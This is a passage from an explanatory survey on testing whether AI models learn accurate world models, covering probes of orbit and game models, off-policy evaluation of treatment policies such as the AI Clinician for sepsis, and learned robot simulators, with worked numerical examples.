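2. Train a separate copy of the model on a few examples of each task. For orbits there were 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
3. Compare the copies' answers on new cases. If the model has organised its knowledge around the state, cases with similar states should get similar answers, and cases with different states should usually get different ones.

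The orbit model did poorly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers also trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. A program then searched for a short formula that matched the model's answers, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true states recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

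That comparison favors the simple method, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer could not have inferred the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the transformer two true forces from each test system, which could in principle have let it infer the effect of the masses. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was again nonsense.

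In their Othello experiments, they trained a model further to predict the board produced by a sequence of moves. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those on the real board. This suggests that such models keep the information they need for the next move but lose some other details of the board.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) explain why ordinary training allows this. A transformer can look back at every earlier token for each prediction, so nothing forces it to keep a compact summary of the current state. They add a second training task, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token. They prove that a model that does both tasks perfectly must summarise everything in the history that matters for the future. In practice,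 they report more compact internal representations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several tokens ahead also raised compression precision on the taxi rides.

### How design changes produced Newtonian forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the missing gravity to the orbit model's design and made three changes.

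The first concerned coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. After training, Liu and colleagues could recover positions from the tokens' internal codes only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. They replaced the bins with continuous numbers.

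This caused small errors to accumulate until the predicted planet fell into its sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the positions during training, so the model learned to handle its own errors.

The third change was to let the model see only the last two positions. For short time steps Δt, Newton's laws give the next position as approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

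where a is the acceleration, or the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so a model that sees only two positions needs something equivalent to the force to predict the curve. A model that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

The probe results matched this reasoning. The probes recovered the force from the network with an R² of about 0.999 for two positions, compared with about 0.9 for 100. For the dimensions of the ellipse, the R² was about 0.998 for 100 positions and 0.9 for two. Liu and colleagues call the two-position network a Newtonian world model and the 100-position network a Keplerian one.

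The Keplerian model made more accurate long-range predictions, so a tester who compared only prediction errors would have preferred it. But if a passing star deflected the planet, an ellipse fitted to its old positions would be wrong, while the force law would still hold.

The reply shows that a transformer can represent a Newtonian force, but it doesn't fully answer the original finding. Liu and colleagues used a probe to show that the force is readable from the model, but they did not repeat the inductive-bias test. Their simulated suns all had the same mass. In the original data the mass varied tenfold, so two positions would not reveal how strongly a particular sun pulls. The researchers chose a limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws.

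### Why a capable agent must contain a world model

These experiments concern models that predict. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents that pursue goals need a world model to be competent over the long range. The paper uses "world model" in the narrow sense, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and the action.

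Their method recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push topples a cup 30% of the time, and the robot can always stand the cup up again. A tester asks the robot to start by pressing one of two buttons. If it presses the left one, it succeeds when at most k of the next 50 pushes topple the cup. If it presses the right one, it succeeds when more than k do.

A perfect agent presses the right-hand button when k is 14 or less and the left-hand one when k is 15 or more, because the chance of at most 14 topples is 45% and of at most 15 is 57%. Changing buttons at this point shows that the robot's behaviour reflects a probability of about 15 in 50, or 30%. Nobody has to carry out the 50 pushes, because the first button press gives the answer.

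For imperfect agents, the theorem limits the error in each recovered probability P to

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. Each push counts as two steps, so with the button press, n = 101 in the example. If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, δ is 0.1 and the error for the cup is at most about 0.07. With 100 times as many steps, it is at most 0.007. But for an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the limit on the error at n = 101 is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself, so a very capable agent can still be badly wrong about rare disasters.

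The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent observes them fully.
- Its rules don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- The limit on failure applies to every goal of the required length, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

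Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, if they achieve more than half the best possible success rate. Cifuentes also points out that an agent that can't see the state can pursue these goals optimally by moving at random after its first choice, because there is no time limit. The result might no longer hold if there were a penalty for slowness.

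Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a world model, even if it performs perfectly. As in the seven-column example, success one step ahead requires very little.

The theorem is limited as an offline check because it guarantees an accurate world model only if the agent is competent, and a tester normally has to watch the agent act to find that out. Without assuming competence, the method can still recover the agent's own view of the world, as long as the agent acts on it fairly consistently. A tester can then compare the recovered 30% with a log of past pushes.

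### Tests on large general models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models trained for a single task. It may not apply to large language models, whose training data includes books about chess, maps and gravity. Tests on large models are usually narrower, and their results soon go out of date.

In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models, all now long out of date, on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3, A is in seat 1" describe the same arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression precision, which measures this consistency. The best model on this measure, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 0.53.

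The 2025 orbit study gave three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of them. The models had to predict the remaining forces for five solar systems, and most of the results were poor. But the prompt called the forces "outcomes" and didn't mention force, so the test measured both whether a model could recognise the quantity and whether it could apply the law of gravitation.

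*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 made illegal moves in 74.7% of positions, GPT-4o in 41.5% and GPT-5 in 33.8%. Illegal moves were most common in unfamiliar positions, as with the small chess models. GPT-5 used its lowest reasoning setting, so its result is weak evidence of how it plays when it can reason for longer, or of how the stronger models released since would play.

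*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave language models 500 illegal chess positions and told them to reject any position that broke the rules. Individual models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of them. Because the test included no legal positions, a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. A tester would need to mix in legal positions to know whether a high-scoring model can recognize illegal positions or just rejects most positions it is given.

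Whole games can be a stricter test, because a model has to get every move right. In *Game Arena* (2026), language models play chess without a list of legal moves and lose the game after four failed attempts at one move. But they receive the current position every turn, so they don't have to work it out from earlier moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) tests this directly by having a network reconstruct the exact board from the moves in 10 million games. It is designed to compare types of network, not finished chatbots.

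A more recent approach is to have a language model write down its world model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tests five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, by having them describe games and social situations as explicit states, actions and probabilities. A program can run these descriptions and look for contradictions, such as an action that leads to a state that doesn't exist. For games, the paper also compares each description with a correct version, measuring how much of the correct version the description covers and how much of the description is correct.

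This comparison covered only up to three moves from the start. It would catch the difference between the two Connect Four boards above, which appears on the third move, but would miss it if column 1 had one more free space on each board. A written description may also differ from whatever the model relies on when it answers a question directly.

### When nobody knows the rules

Nearly all these tests need the true rules. The taxi tests need the street map, and the chess search needs the rules for legal moves. Liu and colleagues found forces because they knew to look for them. Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their 2024 tests is that they work only for fully known worlds with a finite number of states. Balogh and Jelasity remove the finite-state requirement, but the world must still be fully known. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a disease or an economy to compare a model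 with.

Like the consistency checks on forecasts, the compression test needs no answer key, only two histories that lead to the same state. For example, if a robot puts a cup and a plate on a shelf, the shelf ends up the same in either order, so a model should give it the same chance of collapsing for both orders.

Such pairs are easy to construct for shelves and much harder for patients. A patient who takes drug A and then drug B may end up in a different state from one who takes them in the opposite order, even if every recorded measurement is the same. If the model gives the two patients different chances of recovery, the test doesn't show whether the model made a mistake or picked up a real effect of the order that the tester doesn't know about.

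## Estimating the effect of an action from old records

A hospital has records of 10,000 patients with the same illness. Doctors gave half of them a drug, and 80% of those patients recovered, compared with 40% of the untreated patients. The hospital wants to know how many would recover if everybody got the drug.

Two different worlds could have produced these records. In the first, the drug works, and doctors chose who got it more or less at random. In the second, the drug does nothing. Half the patients have mild cases and half have severe ones, and with or without the drug, 85% of the mild cases and 35% of the severe ones recover. Doctors gave the drug to 90% of the mild cases and 10% of the severe ones, so recovery was 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80% among the treated and 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 35% = 40% among the untreated. Treating everyone would lead to 80% recovery in the first world and 60%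 in the second.

If nobody recorded how severe each case was, the two sets of records are identical. A model that predicts 80% for treated patients and 40% for untreated ones is perfectly calibrated on held-out patients in both worlds, with a Brier score of 0.20. Even ten million more records would not help tell the two worlds apart. Severity is a confounder, meaning something that affects both the choice of action and the outcome.

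### Why records of what happened are not enough

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three layers: seeing (what usually happens), doing (what an action would lead to) and imagining (what would have happened otherwise). Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that complete knowledge of one layer almost never settles every question in the layer above. Even complete records of what happens never settle every question about actions, because for any system there is another that would produce exactly the same records but respond differently to some action.

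The drug example has a correlation without an effect, but Bareinboim and colleagues show that there can also be an effect without a correlation. In their example, half of the patients get a treatment, half recover, and the records show no link between the two. The treatment may be useless, or a quarter of all patients may need it to recover and none of them received it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

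Old records can lack much of the information needed to estimate an action's effect. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about what one would observe, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. Even infinite observational data would not supply the missing information.

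Estimating the effect of an action therefore requires more than the records. One option is to add an assumption about what drove the old decisions. If the records include severity, and nothing else influenced both the doctors and the outcome, the hospital can compare treated and untreated patients with the same severity. In the second world, 85% of mild cases and 35% of severe cases recovered, whether or not they were treated. Since half the patients have mild cases, treating everyone would give a 60% recovery rate.

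No statistical test can confirm that the records contain every confounder. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) say that this judgment has to come from people who know the disease and how doctors treat it.

The other option is to use records of random choices. If a computer had assigned the drug by coin flip, the treated and untreated groups would have had about the same share of mild cases, and in the second world about 60% of each group would have recovered. Online shops often have such records. *Stageboost* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to show a shopper a message such as "In n carts" or "Purchased n times". The developers estimate how well its choices would have worked by taking old page views in which a random assignment happened to match the model's choice and counting how many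 led to a purchase.

### Reweighting the records

Off-policy evaluation compares a new policy with records made under an old one. Its main technique is importance weighting, and the *Stageboost* method is a simple case of it. Importance weighting also works when the old policy favoured some actions over others, as long as it tried them all.

Let s stand for what the records say about a patient, a for the action, and r(s, a) for the average outcome, with recovery counting as 1. The old policy chooses a with probability π_old(a | s), and the new policy with probability π_new(a | s). The new policy's average outcome, V, is a sum over all patients and actions:

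V = Σ P(s) × π_new(a | s) × r(s, a)

The records contain each combination of s and a with frequency P(s) × π_old(a | s). Multiplying and dividing by π_old gives

V = Σ P(s) × π_old(a | s) × w × r(s, a), where w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

The new policy's average outcome is estimated by averaging w times the outcome across the old records, where w is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. If the new policy would take the recorded action twice as often as the old one did, the record counts double.

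To evaluate "treat everyone" in the second world, the hospital gives untreated patients a weight of 0, treated mild cases a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and treated severe cases a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. Of the 4,500 treated mild cases, 3,825 recovered, which count as 4,250 after weighting. Of the 500 treated severe cases, 175 recovered, which count as 1,750. The total is 6,000 recoveries out of 10,000 patients, or 60%, which is correct.

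Weighting still requires the hospital to record severity. Without those records, the hospital would know only that doctors treated half the patients, so it would give every treated patient a weight of 2 and get 4,000 × 2 / 10,000 = 80%.

When a patient receives several treatments in a row, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the steps. The probabilities of how the patient's body responds to each dose are the same under both policies, so they cancel and the evaluator doesn't need to know them. The old policy's probabilities are still needed. A shop that randomised its messages knows them exactly, but a hospital has to estimate them from what doctors did, which adds another source of error.

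### Using a model, or a model and weights together

A model-based estimate replaces the weights with a model, fitted to the records, that predicts what follows each action. The evaluator uses this model to estimate what would happen under the new policy. A learned simulator is an elaborate version of such a model. Model-based estimates vary less from sample to sample than weighted ones, but they are only as accurate as the model's predictions for the actions the new policy takes, and those actions may have the fewest records.

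Suppose the hospital's model gets mild cases right but predicts that 50% of treated severe cases will recover, when the true figure is 35%. It will estimate that treating everyone leads to 67.5% recovery instead of 60%.

A doubly robust estimate uses the weights to correct the model. For each record, the evaluator takes the model's prediction for the new policy and adds

w × (actual outcome − the model's prediction for the recorded action).

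The model predicted that 250 of the 500 treated severe cases would recover, but 175 did. Each error has a weight of 10, so the correction is −75 × 10 / 10,000, or −7.5 points, which brings the estimate back to 60%. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, its errors would have averaged zero and the weights would not have mattered. The estimate is therefore right, given enough data, if either the model or the weights are right. It is still wrong if the records lack a confounder, because then both the model and the weights are wrong. This method also can't correct the model for an action that nobody tried.

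### When the old policy rarely did what the new one would do

Suppose the old policy chose the new policy's action 10% of the time, independently at each step. Five matching choices in a row would appear in one record in 100,000 (0.1 to the power 5), and each of those records would get a weight of 100,000. A million records would contain about ten such matches. If half of those ten patients survived, the margin of error on the survival rate would be 31 percentage points. For a policy that makes only one decision, one record in ten would match, and the margin of error would be 0.3 points.

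Coverage is the extent to which the records include what the new policy would do. It shrinks exponentially with the number of steps unless the new policy is very similar to the one that produced the records. If the two policies agree 90% of the time at each step, 12% of 20-step records match the new policy all the way through, compared with about one in a million at 50% agreement.

The effective sample size shows how much information remains after weighting:

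effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of records. In the drug example, the 5,000 treated patients have an effective sample size of 1,800, because the 500 severe cases carry half the total weight.

Gottesman and colleagues applied a simpler count, the number of patients with nonzero weight, to a sepsis treatment policy they had trained. Of the 3,855 patients in their test set, on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended. Those 25 had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the policy. A policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

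Weighted importance sampling can make estimates from small samples less erratic by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. It keeps the estimate within the range of recorded outcomes but introduces some bias, and it can't provide data on patients missing from the records.

Researchers call the loss of coverage over many steps the curse of horizon. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposed weighting individual states, such as "low blood pressure, moderate dose", by how often each policy visits them, instead of weighting whole histories. An evaluator can then learn about the first step from one patient and the fifth from another. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines these weights with a model of later outcomes.

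This works only if a patient's prospects depend on the current state and not on how the patient reached it. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that if this assumption holds and the rules of the system stay the same over time, an evaluator can assess a very different policy even from one long history. If the rules may change over time, long-horizon evaluation is feasible only for policies close to the old one. The assumption that only the current state matters is hard to defend in medicine, because a blood-pressure reading after ten hours of heavy treatment may mean something different from the same reading on arrival.

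### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere published in 2018, recommends treatment for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It chooses among 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The developers built it from records of about 17,000 admissions at a Boston hospital. They sorted each four-hour period of a patient's stay into one of 750 states, then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, to find the doses that led to the highest estimated survival.

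They then applied weighted importance sampling to about 79,000 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. Taken literally, 84.5 means that at most about 8% of patients would die under the AI's policy, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital. Imperial announced that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time (Wighton, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*).

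To avoid discarding every patient whose doctor departed from the policy even once, the developers evaluated a version of the policy that followed the AI's advice 99% of the time and chose something else 1% of the time. This kept all the records in the calculation, but largely the same records determined the estimate. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 options, a single disagreement reduces a record's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

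Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had described the dangers earlier that year. Using the same Boston database, they found that weighted importance sampling rated a policy of never giving either treatment above every alternative, including their own policy and the doctors'. The only records that match this policy are those of patients who received neither treatment, and doctors withhold treatment mostly from people who are not very ill.

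A doubly robust version gave the learned policy the better score instead, but its model made that score somewhat too high. On the study's scale, 50 would have meant that nobody died. The model-based estimate was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave in about half the usual time.

Gottesman and colleagues also examined a popular informal argument, which the AI Clinician's developers used too, that an AI's recommendations are good if patients whose doses were closest to them had the lowest death rate. They found a similar pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get much larger doses and die more often. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so patients whose doses were far from almost any recommendation tended to be the sickest.

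Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made the most direct criticism in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in the AI Clinician's published results, giving no drugs scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 versions its developers built. They argued that when a policy disagrees with doctors on the hardest cases, those cases get almost no weight, so deaths among them barely lower the policy's score. They also objected to the four-hour periods. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one period, the summary may show a vasopressor given at normal pressure, which is a misleading example to learn from.

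Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients and showed a case where it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this was a different model, trained only on patients who had received both treatments, and that one chosen patient proves nothing. That part of the reply is convincing. They also stressed that their own system was a proof of concept, not a device ready for patients.

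Their other answers are weaker:

- They agreed that the no-drug policy scores well because the method keeps only the healthiest patients, but said that the AI's policy can't have the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This shows that the AI does not simply withhold drugs. It doesn't show that the patients who match its advice are typical.
- In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the patients had received the recommended treatment. But at 5% a step, five matching steps in a row would appear in about one record in three million.
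- When they simulated patients with their model, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in reality. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments. The check supports the model's account of what happened under the old policy, and both worlds in the drug example would pass a check like that.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and called for tests on current patients before any clinical use. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), also about sepsis, reports no off-policy estimates, on the grounds that they may fail to separate obviously good policies from obviously bad ones. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) uses several estimators, and its "AI Clinician II" scored higher than both the doctors and the original AI Clinician on three of them.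 For one of the three, the developers limited each patient's weight to ten billion. All three use the same records, so a confounder missing from those records could bias them all.

### What happened after the offline result

Later work on the AI Clinician has moved closer to clinical use but has not measured whether the system saves lives. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards and tested the system against them, again using old data. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to measure how the system's suggestions change what doctors prescribe, but not whether patients do better.

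Imperial also planned two studies in four intensive-care units in the UK. The first aimed to confirm that the software runs reliably, according to its protocol, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*. Off-duty doctors saw the software's recommendations, so they could not affect care. The second study would run the system in real time beside patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes it as a feasibility study with 64 planned participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial. Another copy of the registry record, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, lists a planned completion date of June 2023, a last update in February 2023 and a status of "unknown".

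Nobody seems to have run the randomised trial that could settle the matter, so eight years later we still don't know whether the original estimate of 84.5 is roughly right or badly wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, describes most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment as also retrospective.

### Comparisons with live experiments

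Off-policy estimates are much easier to check on a website, where an A/B test can assign users at random to one of two versions. But Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) show in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that an A/B test can pick the worse version more often than offline evaluation does, even though it measures each version far more accurately.

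Offline evaluation can estimate the difference between two versions more precisely than an A/B test, even when its estimate for each version is less precise. An A/B test measures the two versions on different users, so the errors are independent. Offline evaluation scores both versions on the same records, so much of the error cancels, as it does when two models answer the same test questions. Suppose each offline estimate has a standard error of 3 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.95. The standard error of the difference is √(9 + 9 − 2 × 0.95 × 9), or 0.95 points. An A/B test with a standard error of 1 point for each version has a standard error of 1.41 points for the difference.

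Errors that the two estimates share cancel when we compare them. This helps rank the versions but doesn't correct the estimates, which may both be 3 points too high. If the old policy often did what version A does and almost never what version B does, the estimate for B will have much larger errors, and most of them won't cancel because the estimate for A doesn't share them.

Konishi and colleagues use their finding to improve A/B tests rather than replace them. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) has a similar aim, and uses importance weights so that a user who saw version A also counts towards version B when B would have made the same choice. The gain is substantial when the versions are similar, but the method becomes an ordinary A/B test when they have no useful overlap.

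*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that YouTube engineers used importance weights, capped at about 20 (e³), to train a recommender from old records. In live experiments, viewing time fell by 0.52% when they raised the cap to about 148 (e⁵). The lower cap introduces more bias, but it stops a few records with extreme weights from dominating. The experiments tested weighting as a training method, so they are only indirect evidence about its accuracy as an evaluation method.

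Simulated deployments are easier to arrange than real ones but provide weaker evidence. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) ranked policies with doubly robust estimates and then ran the policies in a simulated online environment. The simulation followed the same rules as the process that generated the offline data, so the paper calls the result best-case evidence.

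### Warning signs that an evaluator can compute

An evaluator with only old records can't prove that an off-policy estimate is right, but can often discover that it is unreliable:

- Average the weights over all the records. The result should be close to 1, because the new policy's probabilities add up to 1. With 10,000 records in the five-step example above, there is a 90% chance that no record matches and the average is 0.
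- Compute the effective sample size, and the share of the total weight that belongs to the ten heaviest records. If those ten carry most of it, the estimate is a report on ten patients.
- Compare the heavily weighted patients with everyone else. An average stay of 3.7 periods instead of 13 would have revealed that Gottesman and colleagues' 25 patients were unusual, even if there had been 2,500 of them.
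- Estimate the value of the old policy and compare it with what actually happened. A method that fails this test is broken, though one that passes may still be wrong about the new policy.
- Run the same method on policies that are obviously bad, such as random treatment or none. If they score about as well as the new policy, its score means little.
- Look for impossible results, such as a survival rate above 100%. Gottesman and colleagues' unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude, on a scale that ran from −100 to 100.
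- Repeat the analysis with a different but equally reasonable way of grouping patients. When Gottesman and colleagues merely changed the random starting point of the program that sorted patients into 100 groups, the new policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices.
- Calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. In the drug example, if the drug does nothing, the 40-point gap in recovery must equal the difference in the share of mild cases between treated and untreated patients, multiplied by the difference in recovery between mild and severe cases. The second difference can't exceed 100 points, so the first must be at least 40. If doctors at the hospital are confident that the two groups were more alike than that, severity can't explain the whole gap.

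Some of these problems have a partial remedy. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only policies that stay close to what doctors already do, and policies that offer several acceptable treatments instead of one, because more of the old records will then match the policy. This way, an evaluator can get a usable estimate for a small change in dose, but not for a treatment that doctors have never tried.

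## Trying actions in a learned simulator

Reweighting old records can't evaluate a policy whose actions nobody has tried. A learned simulator at least gives an answer. Developers train a world model on recordings that pair a robot's video with the commands sent to its arm. They then let a new policy act inside the model. For a robot that pushes cups, the loop is:

1. The tester gives the policy and the world model a photograph of a real table with a cup on it.
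2. The policy outputs an action, such as moving the gripper 2 cm to the left.
3. The world model generates the image that it predicts will follow.
4. The policy receives the generated image and chooses its next action, and the loop repeats.
5. A person, or a model that can interpret video, decides whether the policy succeeded.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) gives the main argument for this approach. There are many tasks and policies but only one physical world, so a single world model could in principle evaluate any policy on any task.

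A learned simulator encodes many claims about the effects of actions, such as "if the gripper pushes here, the cup will topple". Using it to verify a model's claims is circular unless someone also checks the simulator. If the claim about the cup is false, running the policy more times only repeats the mistake. Testers therefore compare success rates in the simulator with success rates on real robots.

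The judge needs checking too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested an automatic judge on 48 real robot runs, half of them successful. The judge labeled six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other errors. At that error rate, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would score 40% and one that succeeds 80% of the time would score 85%, so the gap between them would shrink from 60 points to 45.

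### Agreement with real robots

Many studies report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) as well as the correlation between simulated and real success rates. For each policy, the tester finds the other policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference between their real success rates and its own. The MMRV is the average of these differences across all policies. If three policies have real success rates of 80%, 70% and 30%, and the simulator swaps the first two, the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or 0.067.

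For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. Researchers compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged each 8-second run. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. The researchers also changed the background, added small or large toys, or asked the robot to handle an unfamiliar object. For the best policy, the simulator predicted how much each change would reduce performance with a correlation of 0.86 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06. The project took more than 1,600 real trials.

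*WorldGym*, by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, compares three robot policies' success rates in a learned simulator with their rates on real robots. According to a Papernotes summary, the real rates over 17 tasks were 70.6% for OpenVLA, 20.0% for Octo and 18.5% for RT-1-X. The simulated rates were 67.4%, 23.8% and 15.5%. The order matches, but with ten real trials per task, the standard error of the difference between Octo and RT-1-X is about 4 points. The real trials don't show which of those two is better, so ranking them in the same order is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

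Other developers report even higher correlations. *ProWorld* (2026) gives 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, a study by the company Runway of its own simulator, also gives 0.95, over eight policies. *RoboScape* (2025) gives 0.953, but its "policies" are one policy saved at different stages of training, and it compares the learned simulator with a physics simulator. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks, with only five real runs for each combination.

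| Study | Policies | Compared with | Correlation | Simulated success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 8 versions of one policy | Real robots | 0.86 across altered scenes, for one version | Too low |
| Quevedo and colleagues | 3 | Real robots | 0.78 across tasks | Within 4 points on average, in both directions |
| *ProWorld* | 12 policy–task pairs | Real robots | 0.95 | Too high for poor policies |
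| Runway | 8 | Real robots | 0.95 | Not evaluated |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 3 | Real robots | Higher than an earlier simulator's | Too high |
| *RoboScape* | Stages of one policy | Physics simulator | 0.953 | Not the focus |

The MMRV is an average, so Runway's value of 0.033 doesn't support its interpretation that the worst ranking error between any two policies is negligible. The MMRV would also be 0.033 if the simulator ranked eight policies correctly except for swapping one pair whose real success rates differed by 13 percentage points.

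### Why a high correlation may not carry over to a new policy

With three policies, even a simulator that gave out random scores would reach a correlation of 0.95 about 10% of the time. A high correlation is also easy to get when one policy is much better than the rest. Suppose the real success rates are 70%, 20% and 19%, and the simulator gives 60%, 20% and 30%. The correlation is 0.97, even though the simulator ranks the two weaker policies in the wrong order, 10 points apart.

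With eight policies, a correlation of 0.95 is unlikely to be due to luck, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.99. But even if the true correlation is 0.95, and real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical error in predicting one of them is about 8 points. That is accurate enough to separate strong policies from weak ones, but not to choose between two versions that differ by 5 points.

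A new policy may also do things that none of the tested policies did, which can make the world model's estimates much less accurate. In their first study, Quevedo and colleagues compared their world model with a conventional robot simulator, LIBERO, by testing OpenVLA on four groups of tasks. The world model underestimated OpenVLA's success rate on all four, for example giving 69% where LIBERO gave 91%. They then added random noise to OpenVLA's actions, which made the robot move in ways missing from the training data. With the mildest noise, the success rate in LIBERO fell to 9%, but the world model gave 50%.

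The paper reports that the world model preserved the relative rankings. This is true among the three noise levels tested, but not when the original policy is included. Averaged over the four groups, OpenVLA without noise succeeded about 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model, where the noisy version succeeded 50% of the time. The margins of error are wide enough that this reversal could be due to chance, but the original policy's lead of more than 50 points in LIBERO disappeared in the world model.

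The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states. Simulators' results also vary between tests. Ctrl-World beat Cosmos-Predict 2.5 in the test by Shang and colleagues, but in the tests for *ProWorld* its correlation with real results was only 0.33, against 0.67 for a different Cosmos model.

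### World-in-World

A world model can also help an agent choose its actions, which tests the model near the top of the L0–L7 ladder. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides four closed-loop environments for this. The agent proposes a few plans, the world model generates what the agent would see under each one, and the agent carries out all or part of the best plan before looking again. Conventional software simulators stand in for the real world.

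| Environment | Size of test | Agent alone | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 551 episodes | 50.3% correct | 64.8% |
| Finding the place shown in a photograph | 144 episodes | 35.4% success | 46.5% |
| Exploring a building to answer a question | 184 questions | Score of 45.7 out of 100 | 48.6 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 4 tasks, 50 episodes each | 44.5% success | 46.5% |

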